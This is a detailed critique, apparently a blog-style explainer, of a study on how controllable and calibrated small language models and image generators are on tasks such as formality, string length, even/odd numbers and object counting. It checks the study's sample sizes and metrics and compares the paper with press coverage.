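The paper's appendix also suggests estimating which average values the user can bring about. This would reveal a model that ignores the user, because its average would be the same for every request. However, each average requires many runs of the same request. For formality, with an error of at most 0.1 in each average and ε = δ = 0.05, running 160 requests 1,983 times each would satisfy the appendix's formulas. That is about 317,000 texts from a single starting context. The resulting interval could again include averages the user can't bring about, if the averages jump from one level to another.

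### A test for toxicity

The two theorems can also serve as a statistical test. In an appendix example, Cheng and colleagues imagine a user testing the hypothesis that prompting can produce toxicity scores across the whole range from 0 to 0.4. A tolerance of 0.05 divides this range into 8 bins, and a bin counts if its probability is at least 0.001. The estimate covers only 0 to 0.07 and 0.5 to 0.8. Most of the target range is missing, so the user rejects the hypothesis at the 5 percent level.

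The example's sample size of 2,204 is too small. It should be 5,073, which is log(0.05/8) / log(0.999) rounded up. With 2,204 conversations, a bin with a probability of exactly 0.001 has an 11 percent chance of never appearing. If all eight bins were at this threshold, the test would reject the hypothesis about 61 percent of the time even though it was true. A sample of 5,073 would keep that error rate to at most 5 percent.

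Even with enough conversations, the test may not measure what the user cares about. It checks whether the model can reach every level of toxicity between 0 and 0.4. A user who wants harmless text doesn't need a score of 0.3, and the model in the example can produce texts that score close to 0. A user who wants to know whether the score always stays below 0.4 would need to look at the results between 0.5 and 0.8, which the test doesn't use. If the estimate had covered only 0 to 0.07, the test would still have rejected the hypothesis, even though the sample would have contained no toxic text.

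### Several properties at once

A model that is controllable for each of two properties may not be controllable for both together. For example, a model might be able to write at every level of formality and with every average word length, but always use long words in formal texts and short words in informal ones, so a user could not get a formal text in short words. With ten bins for each property, the model would reach every bin for each property but only ten of the 100 combinations. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe certifying several related properties jointly as a natural next step.

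The difficulty is the number of conversations required. By the earlier calculation, in which p shrinks as the number of bins grows, 100 combinations take 757 conversations from a single starting context. Four properties with ten bins each make 10,000 combinations, which would take 122,055 conversations.

The tester needs fewer conversations if most combinations never occur. If the model in the example spread its texts evenly over its ten combinations, each would have a probability of 10 percent. The usual threshold of 5 percent would then be low enough, and 149 conversations would be enough. But the tester would have to know this beforehand, or risk missing combinations that occur only rarely.

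Cheng and colleagues suggest using only two bins, safe and unsafe, but this reduces the number of conversations needed only modestly. With p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, two bins require 3,688 conversations, compared with 5,073 for eight. The number stays high mainly because the test looks for outcomes that happen only once in a thousand conversations.

High coverage is also not a good sign when the two bins are safe and unsafe outputs. A model that can produce both has a coverage of 1. A model that produces only safe outputs has a coverage of one half, but so does a model that produces only unsafe ones, so the user has to check which bin is in the set.

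## What happened when models were asked for an even or an odd number?

Of the three language models, only Qwen3-4B produced both even and odd numbers from every starting context in the sample. Gemma3-4B did this for only one of the two kinds, and SmolLM3-3B for neither. Both models still usually wrote the kind of number the user asked for, and a few mistakes could account for their results.

### The prompts and the scores

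The zero-shot prompt is the sentence "Generate a strictly positive even integer", or the same sentence with "odd". The five-shot prompt first gives five example requests with answers: 31 for odd, 94726 for even, 7 for odd, 200 for even and 2399 for odd. Each example, like the real request at the end, includes the instruction "Only generate the integer and nothing else." The zero-shot prompt lacks this instruction, so any difference in results between the two prompts could come from the instruction as well as from the examples. The examples also include correct answers to both possible requests, so a model could succeed every time by copying 7 or 200.

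After a wrong answer, the program sends a correction with the kind of number the user wanted, what the model gave instead, and an instruction to try again and write only the integer. The conversation ends when the model answers correctly or after the fifth turn. A correct final answer may have taken as many as four corrections, so the scores at turn five don't show how often a model was right the first time.

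The measuring function sorts replies into even numbers, odd numbers and errors, which are replies that the program can't convert to an integer. A reply that gives a correct number within a sentence may therefore count as an error. Errors count as wrong answers, but the model is only supposed to reach two values, even and odd, so coverage can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

Each model had two conversations from each of 61 starting contexts, 122 in all. The results confirm that one conversation in each pair asked for an even number and the other for an odd number. Qwen3-4B always gave the kind of number requested, and it produced both kinds from all 61 contexts. It could not have done so if the software had drawn the requests at random, because about half of the contexts would then have had the same request twice.

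With two conversations per context, the accuracy for each context can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent, so the smooth shapes in the plots by Cheng and colleagues represent just three possible values. The F1 score adds a little information. If a model answers the request for an odd number correctly but fails on the request for an even one, its accuracy is 50 percent whether the failed answer was an odd number or an error. Its F1 score, the plain average of the scores for odd and even numbers, is 0.33 if the failed answer was an odd number and 0.5 if it was an error.

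### Results for the three models

Cheng and colleagues give detailed scores only for five-shot prompts, which worked best overall. The table shows the results at turn five. The first two columns of results are for greedy decoding, and the last is for random decoding.

| Model | Coverage (greedy) | Match with the request (greedy) | Coverage (random) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.00 | high on average, but varies between contexts | 1.00 |
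| Qwen3-4B | 1.00 | perfect | 1.00 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.50 | near perfect, but varies between contexts | 1.00 |

Under greedy decoding, Qwen3-4B was right in all 122 conversations by the fifth turn. It was the only one of the three models to be both fully controllable and perfectly calibrated on this task.

SmolLM3-3B has the lowest possible coverage, yet Cheng and colleagues report that its average accuracy and average F1 score are high. They use it as their example of a model that is almost perfectly calibrated but not controllable.

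Gemma3-4B is in between. Its coverage of 0.50 means it produced one kind of number from all 61 contexts but failed to produce the other kind from at least one.

All three models are small. The study also compares Qwen3 models of different sizes, but not on this task. The main text suggests otherwise because it mistakenly gives the string-length task the even-or-odd task's number.

### How two mistakes can reduce coverage to zero

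Under greedy decoding, each starting context can lead to only two conversations. If neither ends with an even number, that context alone removes "even" from the estimated controllable set.

Suppose that a model answers both requests correctly from 60 of the 61 contexts. From the remaining one, it writes an odd number whatever the user asks for, so only the request for an odd number succeeds. The model is right in 121 of 122 conversations, or 99.2 percent, but its coverage falls to 0.5.

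Now suppose a second bad context, from which the model always writes an even number. This removes "odd" as well. The model is still right in 120 of 122 conversations, or 98.4 percent, but its coverage is 0. A single context can have the same effect if the model gets both conversations wrong.

| What the model does | Correct answers | Accuracy | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows every request | 122 | 100% | 1 |
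| Always writes an odd number from one context | 121 | 99.2% | 0.5 |
| Always writes an odd number from one context and an even number from another | 120 | 98.4% | 0 |
| Gives only errors from one context | 120 | 98.4% | 0 |
| Always writes an odd number from all 61 contexts | 61 | 50% | 0.5 |

The model in the last row ignores the user completely, yet its coverage is the same as in the second row. So coverage alone can't show whether Gemma3-4B got stuck in one conversation or in dozens.

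The accuracy scores limit how many contexts can be bad. If a value is unreachable from a context, the request for that value must have failed there, so each bad context accounts for at least one mistake. A model that made six mistakes can have at most six bad contexts.

This casts doubt on the verdict for SmolLM3-3B. If near-perfect calibration means an accuracy of at least 95 percent, the model made at most six mistakes in 122 conversations. It therefore produced even numbers from at least 55 of the 61 contexts, and odd numbers from at least 55. That is just over 90 percent, which meets the study's definition of controllability. With two mistakes or fewer, the sample would be evidence that each value belongs in the controllable set, by the test described in the previous section. But if the accuracy was only 90 percent, the model could have failed in up to twelve contexts. If it failed to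 produce the same value in all twelve, the verdict would be justified for that value.

The same reasoning applies to Gemma3-4B, whose calibration Cheng and colleagues also describe as near perfect. Both verdicts could hold even if the models succeeded from more than 90 percent of all starting contexts. But the verdicts show that the opening of a conversation can matter even when it has nothing to do with the request, and that four corrections don't always help.

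### The main text, the appendix and the press

In the main text, Cheng and colleagues write that Gemma3-4B "achieves strong results" when asked for an even or an odd number, with "near perfect calibration". In the appendix, they write that the same model "surprisingly is not controllable" over the full set of values, though they call the task trivial for humans.

The first statement is mainly about calibration and the second is about controllability, so they don't contradict each other. As the example shows, a model can be right 99 percent of the time and still have a coverage of one half. But someone who read only the main text would not learn that Gemma3-4B had failed the study's own test on this task. The opposite happens with formality, where the appendix states that Gemma3-4B "excels", because its coverage is complete with five-shot prompts, while the main text describes its calibration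 as poor.

The Decoder opens its article with this task, reporting that Gemma3-4B "handles this task with near-perfect calibration, while SmolLM3-3B fails completely." The statement about Gemma3-4B is correct but incomplete. SmolLM3-3B did fail completely in the sense that its coverage was 0, but on average it did well at writing the kind of number requested. Most readers would understand the sentence to mean that it failed at this.

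The comparison is misleading because it uses calibration for one model and controllability for the other. Both models did well on calibration and fell short on controllability, with coverages of 0.5 and 0, a difference that could be due to a single conversation. The sentence also leaves out Qwen3-4B, the only model that passed on both counts. The Decoder reports further down that Qwen3-4B was perfectly controllable and that Gemma3-4B struggled with controllability despite its near-perfect calibration. It doesn't mention SmolLM3-3B's high accuracy.

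### Random decoding

Cheng and colleagues repeated the five-shot experiment with random decoding. They set the temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens, to 0.7. They set top-p to 0.9, which limits each choice to the most probable tokens that together account for 90 percent of the probability.

All three models now had a coverage of 1.00, but their calibration got worse. SmolLM3-3B went from complete failure to complete success by the study's main measure, yet it became less likely to write the kind of number the user wanted. Changing the decoding method removed every difference in coverage between the models on this task, although Cheng and colleagues state in the main text that the choice between greedy and random decoding "did not affect the high-level trends".

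Random decoding can raise coverage because a single lucky even number is enough for "even" to count as reachable from a context.

However, this explanation works only if there were many conversations per context, and Cheng and colleagues state that they used the same sample sizes as before. With only two conversations per context, coverage can reach 1 only if one conversation produces an even number and the other an odd number in all 61 contexts. Each model would then have written exactly 61 even and 61 odd numbers, with no errors. Qwen3-4B had the same distribution under greedy decoding, but Cheng and colleagues describe these outputs as more diffuse, notably on this task.

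The lower calibration is also hard to explain if each context had two conversations. A model could make mistakes and still have full coverage only if it got both requests from a context wrong, answering "even" with an odd number and "odd" with an even one. If each answer independently had a 95 percent chance of being right, a model would have only a 0.2 percent chance of full coverage. For all three models to have full coverage, their accuracy would have to be extremely high or their mistakes would have to come in matching pairs.

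The random runs may therefore have used more conversations than the paper reports, or the coverage may come from a different calculation. More conversations would make full coverage easy. Suppose a model wrote an even number in 5 percent of conversations and an odd number in the rest, whatever the user asked for. It would have a 99 percent chance of producing both kinds of number from all 61 contexts with the 172 conversations per context that Theorem 1 requires. Its accuracy would be about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

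## How well could language models hit a requested style or length?

On the other three language tasks, results depended heavily on the combination of model and task. Qwen3-4B, for example, could produce texts at every level of formality, but its sentences covered only 7 percent of the range of average word lengths. The table gives coverage at turn five with five-shot prompts.

| Task | Decoding | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
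| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formality | greedy | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Formality | random | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| String length | greedy | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| String length | random | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Average word length | greedy | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Average word length | random | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.64 |

Coverage is hard to compare across tasks because the tolerance of 0.1 is a different fraction of each scale. Five well-placed texts can cover the whole formality scale, but average word length runs from 2 to 10 letters, so covering it takes at least forty sentences.

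### Asking for a percentage of formality

The zero-shot prompt asks the model to generate a story that is, say, 25.65 percent formal, and to write only the story. The five-shot prompt first gives an example for each of five levels:

| Formality | Example |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | Kind sir, please make your way to the terrace. |
| 75% | She bought the book, then she went to the beach. |
| 50% | Hey! Just went to the store. |
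| 25% | Wow I'm so tired. |
| 0% | hey man how's it goin |

None of these "stories" is longer than ten words, and the measuring function doesn't check whether the output is a story. The request follows one of the 61 conversation openings that Mistral-7B wrote. If the model misses the target, the program sends it a message with the direction of the error (too formal or too informal), the requested percentage, the text's score to two decimals and a request to try again.

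Cheng and colleagues cite *Don't lose the message while paraphrasing* (Babakov, Dale and colleagues, 2023) for the scorer. Babakov and colleagues needed to check whether programs had succeeded in rewriting formal sentences as informal ones. Their scorer is a neural network trained on two collections of English text, one of which, GYAFC, contains over 110,000 pairs of formal and informal sentences from Yahoo Answers. On test sentences from the two collections, its scores had rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.76 with the formality labels.

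The network, s-nlp's *roberta-base-formality-ranker*, is weaker on some kinds of text, according to its published description. It correctly sorts 91 percent of the GYAFC test sentences into formal and informal, but only 82 percent when they are in lower case and without punctuation, even though its developers altered capitals and punctuation in the training data to keep it from relying on them too much. Its rank correlation is 0.40 for news text, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for blogs, emails and online answers.

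A network like this is good at telling formal sentences from informal ones, but its score isn't a percentage of formality. Training it to sort sentences into two classes tends to push scores towards 0 and 1, leaving the middle for sentences that are hard to classify. A person couldn't aim for 25.65 percent either without first seeing how the network scores a few texts. The models under test have only the examples and the corrections to go by. The round percentages in the examples suggest that Cheng and colleagues labelled them by hand, so the labels may not match the network's scores.

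### Which levels the models reached

With zero-shot prompts, none of the three models was fully controllable within five turns. All three tended to produce formal text, although the controllable set grew over the conversation. With five examples in the prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached full coverage by turn five, while SmolLM3-3B reached a coverage of 0.57.

Qwen3-4B was also the best calibrated of the three. Its median error was 0.09, so in half of the starting contexts its texts were on average no more than 9 percentage points from the request. Cheng and colleagues call the match between requests and outputs on this task poor overall, even though two of the models had full coverage.

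Copying could account for much of the five-shot result. If the network's scores agreed with the labels of all five examples, a program that repeated the example closest to the request would have a coverage of 0.8 and an average error of 0.0625. It would beat SmolLM3-3B on coverage and Qwen3-4B on accuracy. The labels probably don't match the scores that closely, but a model can still do most of the task by imitating the examples.

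### Examples or corrections?

To see whether examples or corrections helped more, Cheng and colleagues compared the first reply to a five-shot prompt with the fifth reply to a zero-shot prompt. For Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, coverage was wider with five examples and no corrections than with four corrections and no examples. For SmolLM3-3B, coverage was wider with the four corrections.

Examples helped two of the models more than corrections did, possibly because they show the whole scale at once. A correction only gives the score of the text the model has just written. If a model starts with formal texts and stays near them, four corrections give it almost no information about what counts as 20 percent formal. This doesn't explain the result for SmolLM3-3B, which may have been worse at using the examples.

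The two kinds of help also work together. Even with examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B needed further turns to reach full coverage.

### Two conversations with Qwen3-4B

The paper's appendix includes three randomly chosen five-shot conversations with Qwen3-4B. In one, the requested formality is 25.65 percent. The model writes "wow i'm so tired of this weather", which scores 12.27 percent. The program replies that this is too informal. The model then tries "i'm really fed up with the rain today", which scores 25.24 percent, and the conversation ends.

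Cheng and colleagues see the same strategy in all three conversations. Qwen3-4B picks the example whose label is closest to the request, keeps its theme or sentence structure, and then changes a few words at a time. Here it started from "Wow I'm so tired", the example for 25 percent. When asked for 76.19 percent, it based a sentence about catching a train on the 75 percent example, and one correction took it from 64.04 to 76.31 percent.

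The strategy worked less well for a request of 96.31 percent. The first reply repeats the instruction in stiff language instead of telling a story. It begins "Kindly undertake the task of composing a narrative" and scores 99.72 percent. After the first correction, the model writes "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", which scores 99.64. It then replaces "at once" with "immediately" (99.62) and with "without delay" (99.64). Its fifth and last reply repeats the second word for word.

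Lowering a score by a few points is harder when it starts near 100 percent. If the score is the probability that a text is formal, as is usual for such networks, then 99.64 percent means odds of about 277 to 1 and 96.31 percent means odds of 26 to 1. The model therefore had to reduce the odds more than tenfold, whereas in the conversation about the weather it only had to raise them by a factor of about 2.5. Swapping one formal phrase for another would not be enough, and the corrections don't specify how large a change is needed.

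By the study's own measure of coverage, though, this conversation was a success, because the last text was within 3.31 percentage points of the request and the tolerance is 10. The program kept sending correction requests anyway, so it must have used a stricter rule for ending a conversation than for counting a value as reached. Judging from the printed conversations, the cut-off for ending is between 0.41 points, where the conversation about the weather ended, and 3.31 points, where this one continued.

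### Overshooting

Cheng and colleagues found strong overshoots, even though each correction gave the model both the requested formality and the actual score. After a text that was too informal, the model could write one that was too formal, or the reverse. The effect was most visible for Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B with five-shot prompts. The researchers don't report how often overshoots happened or how large they typically were, and none of the three printed conversations shows a strong one. The closest is the sentence about the train, which ended 0.12 points above its target.

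The strict rule for ending a conversation may have contributed. Suppose the request is for 65 percent and the model's text scores 60. That is well within the tolerance, but the program still tells the model that its text was too informal and to try again. In the middle of the scale, small edits can change the score a lot. In the sentence about the train, changing "checked her ticket, and boarded the train" to "presented her ticket, and took a seat on the train" raised the score by 12 points. A similar edit to the text at 60 would bring it to about 72, further from the target than before.

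Overshooting worsens calibration but can improve coverage, because texts that go past their targets still fill in parts of the scale. Full coverage at turn five therefore doesn't show that the corrections brought the texts closer to what the user wanted.

### Strings of 1 to 10 characters

Gemma3-4B did best on string length, with 8 of the 10 lengths in its controllable set, compared with 5 for Qwen3-4B and 4 for SmolLM3-3B. Counting characters is hard for language models because they process text in tokens, which often contain several characters.

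The five examples in the prompt are 2, 4, 5, 7 and 10 characters long. A program that always repeated the example closest to the requested length would have a coverage of 0.5, the same as Qwen3-4B, and would be off by half a character on average.

Coverage may understate how reliable the two better models were. Cheng and colleagues write that Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B generally produced strings of the requested length however the conversation opened. As with even and odd numbers, one wrong answer can remove a value from coverage, so the five lengths that Qwen3-4B missed could come from as few as five wrong answers in 610 conversations, and the two that Gemma3-4B missed from as few as two. The coverage figures don't show whether the true numbers were much higher. SmolLM3-3B's accuracy, by contrast, varied widely with the opening.

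Random decoding gave the same coverage as greedy decoding for all three models. This is a little odd, since random decoding changed the coverage of at least one model on each of the other language tasks. The models may have given their top answers such high probability that sampling made no difference, or the paper may have repeated the greedy results by mistake.

### Average word length

All three models did poorly on requests for higher averages. Gemma3-4B still covered 61 percent of the range, compared with 18 percent for SmolLM3-3B and 7 percent for Qwen3-4B.

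Qwen3-4B often fell back on stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat" and "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog", whose words average 2.17 and 4 letters. Each sentence covers 2.5 percent of the range, so coverage of 7 percent is about what three such sentences would give if the model produced them from every starting context.

The examples in the prompt offer little help with long words. Four of the five average between 3 and 4 letters per word. The fifth is "Stop redistribution!", which the prompt lists as averaging exactly 10, but its two words have 4 and 14 letters, so the average is 9. If a model started from the nearest example and changed a few words, the strategy Cheng and colleagues saw in the formality task, it would have almost nothing to start from for most of the range. Even so, repeating the five examples would cover 12.5 percent of the range, more than Qwen3-4B did.

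With random decoding, SmolLM3-3B's coverage rose from 0.18 to 0.51. But random decoding generally made calibration worse, so, as on the even/odd task, the higher coverage doesn't mean that the model followed the requests better.

Qwen3-4B had the lowest coverage on this task but full coverage on formality and on even and odd numbers. Compared with the other models, Gemma3-4B did better on this task than on even and odd numbers. A user couldn't have predicted either result from the other tasks.

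### Larger Qwen3 models

Cheng and colleagues ran Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the same three tasks, with zero-shot prompts. Coverage and calibration improved with model size on all three, but the pattern of improvement differed between tasks.

For string length, most of the improvement came between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, with smaller gains after that. For average word length, there was a sudden jump at 4 billion. The 4-billion-parameter model covered only 7 percent of the range with five-shot prompts, so either coverage was still low after the jump or the examples made this model worse, which is quite possible given how lopsided they were.

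For formality, coverage kept rising up to 14 billion parameters, but calibration levelled off earlier. The paper's main text puts the levelling off at 4 billion parameters, while the figure's caption puts it at around 8 billion for Pearson's correlation. The text also describes conversations of five turns and the caption only one. The figure's coverage axis label refers to turn five, which supports the text. The Decoder reports that "most improvements plateaued around 4 billion parameters", which fits the main text on calibration but not the continued rise in coverage.

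Cheng and colleagues report that even the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, had an average formality error of about 0.25, compared with 0.33 for texts of random formality. This is no better than a program that ignores the request and always produces a text with a formality score of 0.5. Because requests are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that program would also be off by 0.25 on average.

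The error alone doesn't mean that the model's output was unrelated to the requests. A model that wrote completely formal text for every request above 50 percent, and completely informal text for every request below, would also have an average error of 0.25. Its output would still follow the requests fairly closely, with a Pearson's correlation of 0.87, though users couldn't get anything between the two extremes.

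With five examples in the prompt, Qwen3-4B had a median error of 0.09. On this task, the small model with examples got closer to the requested score than the 14-billion-parameter model did without them.

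## How well could image generators follow requests for number, position and saturation?

None of the four image generators followed requests reliably. FLUX-s, the best at counting, typically missed the requested number by three or four objects. The models tended to put objects in the centre of the picture regardless of the position requested, and the saturation of their pictures was almost unrelated to the percentage requested. Unlike the language models, they received no worked examples or corrections.

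### The four models

Image generators of this kind start from random noise and, guided by the prompt, turn it into a picture over a series of steps. The same prompt gives a different picture if the starting noise is different.

Cheng and colleagues give only short forms of the models' names, but these match four known models. FLUX-s and FLUX-d are evidently FLUX.1 schnell and FLUX.1 dev from the German company Black Forest Labs. Both have 12 billion parameters, according to *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025), but schnell (German for "fast") needs only one to four steps, while dev usually takes dozens. SDXL is Stable Diffusion XL from Stability AI. *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis* (2024) introduced DMD2, a faster version of SDXL that needs only one or four steps. The study therefore includes a fast and a slow model from each of two families.

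### Turning a picture into a number

Cheng and colleagues count objects with OWLv2, a detector that Minderer, Gritsenko and Houlsby (2023) introduced in *Scaling Open-Vocabulary Object Detection*. OWLv2 takes a picture and a text query such as "dog", and returns a rectangle around each dog it finds, with a confidence score. A program discards the rectangles with low scores and counts the rest. The coordinates of each rectangle also show where the object is in the picture.

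OWLv2 can search for almost anything that has a name because it was trained on over a billion web images and their accompanying text. *A Computer Vision Pipeline for Individual-Level Behavior Analysis* (2025), which uses it to find pigs in overhead video, explains that users set the confidence threshold to suit the application. When counting dogs, the program misses those partly hidden behind others if the threshold is too high, and may count a shadow or the same dog twice if it is too low.

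### Requests for 0 to 20 objects

The prompts for the counting task have the form "White background. 7 dogs." With 21 possible numbers and 80 kinds of object, there are 1,680 different prompts. (The main text adds an "s" to every noun, which would produce "sheeps" and "scissorss". The template in Cheng and colleagues' appendix has no "s".)

FLUX-s did much better than the other three models. Its median Spearman's and Pearson's correlations were both above 0.9, and its median error was 3.52 objects. The median is over the 80 kinds of object, so for half of them the average miss was 3.52 or less. The Decoder reports that the model missed "by around 3.5 objects on average", but that figure is the median, and a few kinds with very large errors would raise the average but not the median.

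A program that always drew 10 objects would miss the requested number by 5.24 on average, and one that drew a random number of objects from 0 to 20 would miss by 6.98. FLUX-s's average error was only about a third lower than that of always drawing 10.

The results varied widely with the object named. The paper plots average errors on a scale that runs up to 50 objects, but a model that never drew more than 20 objects could have an average error of at most 15.2. The detector therefore probably found far more than 20 for some kinds of object. Some of this variation may come from the objects themselves. Twenty trains are harder to fit on a white background than twenty oranges, and it isn't obvious whether a bunch of bananas should count as one object or five.

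Counting is a known weakness of image generators. Binyamin, Tewel and colleagues explain in *Make It Count* that the model has to keep track of each object separately, even when several look identical or overlap, and also get the total right, all implicitly while it generates the picture. *Detection-Driven Object Count Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports that training on labelled examples often fails to fix this because the examples rarely cover every possible count.

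### High correlation, wrong counts

Correlations can be high even if nearly every count is wrong. Suppose a model always draws a third fewer objects than the user asks for, rounded to the nearest whole number:

| Requested | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drawn | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 13 |

Its correlations would be almost perfect. Its average error would be 3.33, close to that of FLUX-s, and it would draw the right number only for requests of 0 and 1. But a user who knew the pattern could get 10 objects by asking for 15. Getting more than 13 would take requests above 20, which the experiment doesn't include.

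FLUX-s probably had a systematic error of some kind too. If its counts had scattered around the requested numbers without leaning either way, a correlation of 0.9 would put a limit on the average error. Requests from 0 to 20 have a standard deviation of 6.06, so the counts would have one of 6.06 / 0.9 = 6.73. The scatter would account for the difference, √(6.73² − 6.06²) = 2.93, and the average error can't be larger than that. A higher correlation would make the limit lower still. The median error of 3.52 is above it, which suggests that for many kinds of object the counts were consistently off, for example too low for large requests. (The argument isn't watertight, because the median error and the median correlation may come from different kinds of object.)

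### Was it the detector?

The results in the table could also come from a generator that drew the right number of objects every time and a detector that missed one in three. Cheng and colleagues report no check of the detector against human counts, so they can't separate the detector's errors from the generator's. The pig researchers did inspect the detector's rectangles by eye.

Later work shows that the study's detector, OWLv2, can fail badly on crowded pictures. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) tested counting programs on pictures from FLUX.2 klein, a newer relative of the FLUX models in the study. For requests of 20 to 30 objects, OWLv2 and another detector, Grounding DINO, had median counts of only 1 to 6. People who counted the objects in some of the same pictures had median counts of 19, 20 and 9 for requests of 20, 25 and 30. A third program, SAM 3, found none of the requested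 objects in 39 percent of the pictures for requests of 12 or more.

OWLv2 can't have failed this badly on most of the pictures by FLUX-s. If its counts had dropped to a handful for requests near 20, their correlation with the requested numbers would have been far below 0.9. But the detector could still have missed a steady share of the objects. It probably isn't the only problem either, since the people who checked pictures by FLUX.2 klein also found the wrong number of objects in most of them.

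The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the measured size of their errors. *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (2026) compared automatic and human counts for two newer image generators, and the automatic counts ranked the two in the opposite order from the human counts in 11 of 140 comparisons. FLUX-s's large lead over the other three models could be real even if the measured error of 3.52 is far from the true one. A person counting the objects in a few hundred of the pictures could show how much of the error came from the detector.

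### Five places in a picture

In the position task, the prompt asks for one object on a white background at the top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right or centre. The measuring function divides the picture into a three-by-three grid of equal cells and uses a detector to find which cell the object is in. The four corner cells and the middle cell match the five possible requests, and an object in any other cell, such as halfway along the left edge, counts as being in none of the five positions.

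Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models controlled position even less well than they controlled number. The models put objects in the centre most often, followed by the two bottom corners and then the two top corners. A model that always used the centre would be right for 20 percent of requests and have a coverage of 0.2. FLUX-s was again the most accurate and reached all five places.

The grid makes it hard to place large objects in the corners. The paper doesn't say whether the whole object has to be inside the cell or only its midpoint. If the whole object has to fit, it can take up at most a third of the picture's width and height. If only the midpoint does, an object wider than two thirds of the picture can't be in a corner unless the picture's edge cuts part of it off. A model that puts a single large object in the middle, as photographers usually do, would fail four of the five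 requests. A person might accept a bus that was clearly left of centre and low down as "bottom left" when the program would not.

### Colour saturation

Saturation is the strength of the colours in a picture. A black-and-white photograph has none, and a picture in pure red has the maximum. Cheng and colleagues don't say how they measured saturation. A common method subtracts the lowest of each pixel's red, green and blue values from the highest, divides the result by the highest, and averages over the whole picture.

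The paper gives different saturation prompts in two places. One asks the model to generate an image with a given percentage of saturation, while the other consists only of the percentage and the word "saturation". Neither includes a subject for the picture, so a model could draw a foggy street for one request and a parrot for the next, and the subject would largely determine how strong the colours were. People also rarely caption pictures with a saturation percentage, so the models probably had few examples to learn from.

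FLUX-s and SDXL produced images across the whole saturation range, from 0 to 100 percent, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1 for every model. Even at a correlation of 0.1, a straight-line relationship with the request would explain only 1 percent of the variation in saturation. Speed doesn't explain which models covered the full range, since FLUX-s is the fast model in its family and SDXL is the slow model in its family.

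A model can achieve full coverage even if the requested percentage has no effect on saturation, because five pictures with well-spaced saturations are enough, as with formality. If each picture starts from different noise, such a spread can arise by chance, and a user who wants a particular saturation has to keep trying. If the noise is always the same, each request always gives the same picture, so a user could list the saturation each request produces, even if the list followed no sensible order.

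### "Not controllable" and "theoretically controllable"

GenCtrl states in its main text that image saturation "is not controllable", but its appendix calls FLUX-s and SDXL "theoretically controllable" on the same task because they reach the whole saturation range. The main text also reports that FLUX-s "failed to control for object location", although the appendix calls it theoretically controllable on that task too.

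The appendix uses the word as the paper defines it, so a value counts no matter which request produces it. The main text uses it more as a user would, to mean getting the result one asked for, which the paper elsewhere calls calibration. In the terms of *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, the two models could produce pictures of any saturation, but users couldn't steer them to a particular saturation. The Decoder correctly reports that the pictures covered the full range of saturation but that their saturation had no real connection with the request.

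But the experiments don't justify even the term "theoretically controllable", because the definition also requires success from at least 90 percent of starting contexts. The counting task used only an empty context, and Cheng and colleagues describe no others for position or saturation. With only one context tested, a value that a model could reach from just half of all contexts would still have a 50 percent chance of counting as controllable.

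The image results therefore show what the models could reach from an empty start, but not whether they would still reach it after an opening request for a crowded street scene or a black-and-white photograph. It also makes little sense to compare the image models' coverage with that of the language models, which had to succeed from all 61 contexts.

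## Do the findings hold for other prompts and for today's larger models?

Newer models still make many of the mistakes seen in the study, especially when they draw a large number of objects or write a long text of an exact length. Better prompts, time to reason and code can reduce these mistakes, and the study's set-up allowed little use of these methods. This evidence comes from other tests of similar abilities. Nobody seems to have published a run of GenCtrl on a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) or an independent replication of the original experiments.

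### A narrow sample

The study covers seven language models from 2025, none with more than 14 billion parameters, and four image generators from 2023 and 2024. The Decoder notes that this excludes models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, which many people use daily.

The wording of the requests varied even less. Each language task had one zero-shot template and one five-shot template, and the image tasks had no five-shot template. The finding that controllability depends on the prompt therefore comes from adding examples and corrections. GenCtrl did not test rewordings of the same request, such as "a five-letter word" instead of "a string of 5 characters".

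Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that the lessons from each task are "only relevant to the setting in that task". But in the same paper they make a much broader claim, that controllability is "a fragile and inconsistent property in modern generative models". They support this by arguing that the tasks are easier than real applications. That is a reason to expect trouble on harder tasks, but not a reason to expect it with better models or better prompts.

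The study's only evidence on larger models is the Qwen3 comparison, in which coverage rose with model size. Cheng and colleagues expected this because control theory links controllability to the range of things a system can do, and larger language models can do more. The trend doesn't show whether the problem persists at frontier scale, though The Decoder cautions against concluding from it that the problem disappears.

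### An unfamiliar scale and a few faulty examples

A request for a story that is "25.65% formal" has no agreed meaning. It could mean that a quarter of the sentences should be formal, or that the whole text should be slightly formal. Success depends on how one particular neural network scores the text, which the request doesn't explain. Colour saturation has a similar problem, but string length and the number of objects don't, because anyone can count characters or objects.

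Cheng and colleagues answer this by manually checking that texts exist at both ends of the formality scale and by letting whoever runs the test choose the measuring function. Neither step helps when the model has no information about the scale.

The objection is serious for the calibration scores but less so for coverage. Suppose a model's scale of formality differs from the network's, so that the network's score is always the square of the requested level. A request for 50 percent then produces a text that scores 25 percent, and a request for 90 percent produces one that scores 81 percent. The average error is about 17 percentage points, but the texts still span the whole scale, so coverage is 1. A difference in scale therefore doesn't explain why the models leaned towards formal text with zero-shot prompts.

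Some of the worked examples also contain mistakes. The word-length prompt gives the wrong average for "Stop redistribution!", and the last example in the string-length prompt lacks the label "Result:" that comes before all the other answers.

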